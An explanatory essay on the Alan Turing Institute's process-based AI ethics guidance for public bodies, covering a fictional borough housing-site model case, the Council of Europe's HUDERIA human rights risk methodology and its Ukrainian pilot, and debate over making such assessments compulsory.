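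The course teaches the Process-Based Governance (PBG) Framework, the Turing's method for turning ethical principles into documented steps across an AI project. Leslie and colleagues divide a project into twelve steps, from deciding whether to build anything to updating or withdrawing the finished system. They want ethical checks throughout because people make choices that matter at every step. For example, someone preparing the data may leave out a measure of deprivation, and an official may later follow a recommendation from the system that they disagree with, for fear of blame.

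Teams start with five prompts called CARE and Act: consider the context, anticipate impacts, reflect on their own purposes and power, engage other people, and act transparently and responsibly. Workshop groups apply the prompts to a tool that detects abusive posts in a public body's online forum. Slang changes quickly, so a tool trained on last year's insults will miss new ones. A team that anticipated this could plan, before launch, to update the tool regularly.

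The guidance then sets out four values, known as the SUM Values because they are meant to support, underwrite and motivate responsible projects. Each responds to a known danger of AI. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) illustrates all four with the example of psychiatrists who use AI to analyse a patient's speech. "Respect" is at stake if the patient does not want a machine listening, and "connect" if the software interferes with the patient's conversation with the doctor. "Care" is at stake if poor data lead to errors that harm the patient. "Protect", the value concerned with justice, is at stake if the developers used data from one part of the population and the system works badly for everyone else.

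These values give a team words for its concerns, but the guidance on what to do comes from six principles, each with its own procedures.

| Principle | What the team has to ensure | Main procedure | Practice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | The project stays sensitive to its effects on the world | Stakeholder engagement and the Stakeholder Impact Assessment | Urban planning |
| Safety | The system is accurate, reliable, secure and robust | Safety self-assessment | Transport |
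| Accountability | Someone is answerable for every stage, and outsiders can audit it | The PBG Log | Education |
| Fairness | The system meets a minimum standard of non-discrimination | Bias self-assessment and a plain-language statement of the fairness criteria | Healthcare |
| Explainability | The team can explain and justify both the process and the results | Regular checks on how well it can explain the system to those affected | Social care |
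| Data stewardship | The data are sound, and personal data stay protected | A factsheet on where the data came from and how good they are | Policing and criminal justice |

A team uses the PBG Log to record in one place which procedures it has chosen, who is responsible for each, when they will repeat it and how they will record the results. An auditor could then see, for example, that a named person had agreed to check the system for bias in March and had not done so.

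The guidance works best when a public body builds its own system. A council that buys a chatbot based on a foundation model may never see the training data, so it could not complete the factsheet properly. Under the guidance, teams should ask which parts come from outside suppliers and whether those suppliers respect human rights, but a supplier can decline to answer.

### The urban planning case

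The two workbooks on sustainability follow one imaginary project from start to finish. Sustainability here covers all of a system's lasting effects on people and is less about the environment than the name suggests. Participants play the planning team of a borough with a housing crisis. Applications from homeless people have risen by 25% in three years, and the council plans to build 10,000 new homes within ten years, half of them affordable. Choosing building sites takes up to ten months, and the team considers only those that developers, landowners and estate agents propose. Each planning application then takes up to three more months and includes a consultation with neighbours.

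The council suggests a machine-learning model that would label every site in the borough suitable or unsuitable for housing. Staff would review the suitable ones and hold a public consultation on them. After that, developers could build on the accepted sites almost automatically. The council would stop consulting neighbours about each application, and an application that got no reply within two working weeks would count as approved.

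The model would learn from 1,300 local sites. The council has already accepted half of them for housing, and the team would label the other half unsuitable. Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023), in *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two*, warn that a model trained this way could repeat old injustices, for instance if deprived areas had missed out on development because they lacked services. The old process also considered only sites that someone had proposed, so some of the "unsuitable" sites may be ones that nobody put forward, which are the sites the model is meant to find.

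Before building anything, the team works out whom the model may affect. Participants get profiles of invented residents and note which characteristics protected by the Equality Act each one has, and what else makes them vulnerable. Hayley, 40, lives in an overcrowded flat near a specialist school for her autistic son. The model could get her a bigger home sooner, but it might be far from any such school. Ali, 17, helps run a community garden. Terry, 27, had to leave the council estate where he grew up when mixed-income homes replaced it, and doubts he can afford to stay in the area.

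The team then considers its own position, since its members may know little about lives like these. Two of the three staff in the profiles live in other boroughs. Finally, it decides how much say to give residents, choosing from four levels: inform, consult, partner and empower. A newsletter only informs people, while a citizens' jury, in which 12 to 24 residents deliberate for two to seven days, can give them real influence over a decision. Leslie and colleagues warn that engagement can turn into public relations, and in the exercise the council overrules any team that chooses to inform or consult.

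The team then carries out a Stakeholder Impact Assessment, a structured review of how the system may affect people and communities. It does this during design, before launch, and at intervals while the system runs. At the design stage, the team considers whether AI is the right solution, whether its definition of "suitable" is fair, and how the system could affect residents' independence, privacy and equal treatment.

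Some of the effects conflict. Faster building would help people like Hayley, but excluding the neighbours would deny residents a say and probably reduce their trust in the council. Leslie and colleagues suggest that a team can think about such a conflict by comparing the consequences of each option or by asking whether a principle rules one out. They let the team decide which approach suits the case.

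Participants vote on whether to build the model. The council then goes ahead, apparently whatever the vote, because the exercise has to continue. But it restores the consultation with neighbours, drops the automatic approvals and starts with a small area.

By the pre-launch assessment, the project has changed. A new planning policy allows housing on commercial sites, so the team has added these to the model, and local businesses now have more to lose. The model was also finding too few sites because it accepted only those with little green or public space, so the team removed the information about green space. The team records both changes in the assessment, which it conducts with a citizens' jury, and launches the model, promising to watch for problems.

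Soon a developer applies to build over Ali's garden, and Terry complains that rents are going up. Katherine, 73, is delighted with a new home adapted to her disability, but the only leisure centre within two kilometres closed last year, and the model's data did not yet show the closure. Meanwhile, the head of planning reports that the team is reviewing applications faster than before.

Participants now have to update the model or withdraw it. The exercise is good because either choice leaves someone worse off. If they update it, they restore the green-space information and refresh the data. The borough still meets its housing target, but rising prices remain a worry and local businesses keep suffering. If they withdraw it, residents can debate what "affordable" should mean, but building slows to its old pace.

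A model can also become less accurate even if nobody changes it. Leslie and colleagues give an example from children's social care, where a parent's childhood in foster care has helped to predict abuse or neglect. If foster care improves, that link weakens, and a model built before the change will flag the wrong families.

The garden is the most revealing part of the case. The team knew before launch that it had removed the green-space information, and it wrote this down. The assessment did not stop the launch, but the record made the cause easy to find afterwards.

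### HUDERIA and human rights

The Turing has also worked on HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's non-binding method for assessing the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation of European states, separate from the European Union. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2022) was the original proposal. The Turing advised on the later drafting in 2022 and 2023, according to *Introducing the HUDERIA* (Pak, 2024). Jayadeva is not one of the proposal's six authors, and no known document connects her with the later drafting.

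The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) has four elements. In the context-based risk analysis, a team studies the system and its setting and decides whether the risks call for further work or for dropping the project. Stakeholder engagement follows much the same steps as it does in the workbooks. The team then examines the possible harms in detail in the risk and impact assessment and writes a mitigation plan to prevent or repair them.

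Teams rate each harm by its scale (how serious it is), its scope (how many people it affects and for how long), its reversibility and its probability. In the housing case, higher rents would have a wider scope than the loss of one garden, but the garden might be harder to restore. HUDERIA has no fixed formula for combining the ratings, so two teams could rank these harms differently.

The Council's AI committee adopted the methodology on 28 November 2024. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, approved it in February 2025. In February 2026 the ministers approved the first supporting resources, which include lists of risk factors for the context-based analysis.

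### Whether the guidance changes decisions

A case set in an invented borough cannot show what real officials would do. The Equality and Human Rights Commission helped to test the introductory workbook, and the Ministry of Justice helped with the two on sustainability, so public bodies have at least been willing to try the exercises. Using them on a live project with a deadline is harder. The best evidence would be the log of a real project that a public body changed or cancelled because of an assessment. The workbooks contain no such log because their cases are deliberately not based on specific projects.

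The Alan Turing Institute's *Impact* page lists HUDERIA's adoption among the Public Policy Programme's real-world effects. Adoption by a committee doesn't guarantee that many people will use a method, but companies in Ukraine have tried HUDERIA in a pilot led by the country's Ministry of Digital Transformation in 2024 and 2025. *From Treaty to Practice*, by Leslie and Klymchuk, describes how each company worked through HUDERIA with a mentor who focused on the law. The companies' products included a video analytics platform, a fitness app, software that fills in doctors' reports, and tools for people managing autism or recovering from trauma.

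The participants asked for basic training in human rights, and the organisers gave them a presentation. They also wanted a way to check compliance with the European Union's AI Act at the same time, and more concrete examples of how severe a harm would be for different groups. The last request suggests that HUDERIA's ratings are hard to apply without precedents. In August 2025 the ministry added HUDERIA to the expertise offered in its AI Sandbox, a scheme that supports companies while they develop and test AI products.

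Leslie and Klymchuk conclude that assessments like these lead to better products when teams have enough support. They are not neutral, since Leslie is the first author of the original proposal and Klymchuk advises a deputy minister in the government that ran the pilot. They also give no example of a product that a company changed or abandoned as a result. Their account is reasonable evidence that companies can get through the process with a mentor's help, but much weaker evidence about what a company would do alone.

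Nobody has to follow any of this guidance, so careless teams, which probably need the assessment most, can skip it. A team that does the assessment still judges its own work, because it decides when to reassess and whether a problem is serious enough to stop for. A council with 10,000 homes to build has a strong reason to carry on. HUDERIA's users may also change the order of its elements or use only some of them.

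Some organisations that study these assessments would like them to have legal force. ECNL and Data & Society, two non-profits, welcomed the Council of Europe's work towards a binding framework on AI and described a standard impact assessment as one tool that could help developers meet their human rights obligations.

Defenders of the guidance can reply that the law already supplies some of this force. British public bodies must assess the effects on data protection when their use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk, and they have duties to promote equality. The Turing team designed the Stakeholder Impact Assessment to cover effects that those legal checks miss. The Council of Europe's binding treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, also requires the states that join to manage AI's risks. But those states need not use HUDERIA, which the Council of Europe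 does not intend as an aid to interpreting the treaty.

Compulsory assessments also have a weakness, since officials can fill in a required form as thoughtlessly as an optional one. The written record may do more good than a penalty would, because a public body that has noted a risk and gone ahead will find it hard to claim later that nobody could have known. This works only if outsiders can read the record, so a duty to publish assessments before launch would answer much of the objection. In the housing case, everyone who used Ali's garden, not only the citizens' jury, could then have learned about the missing green-space information in time to object.
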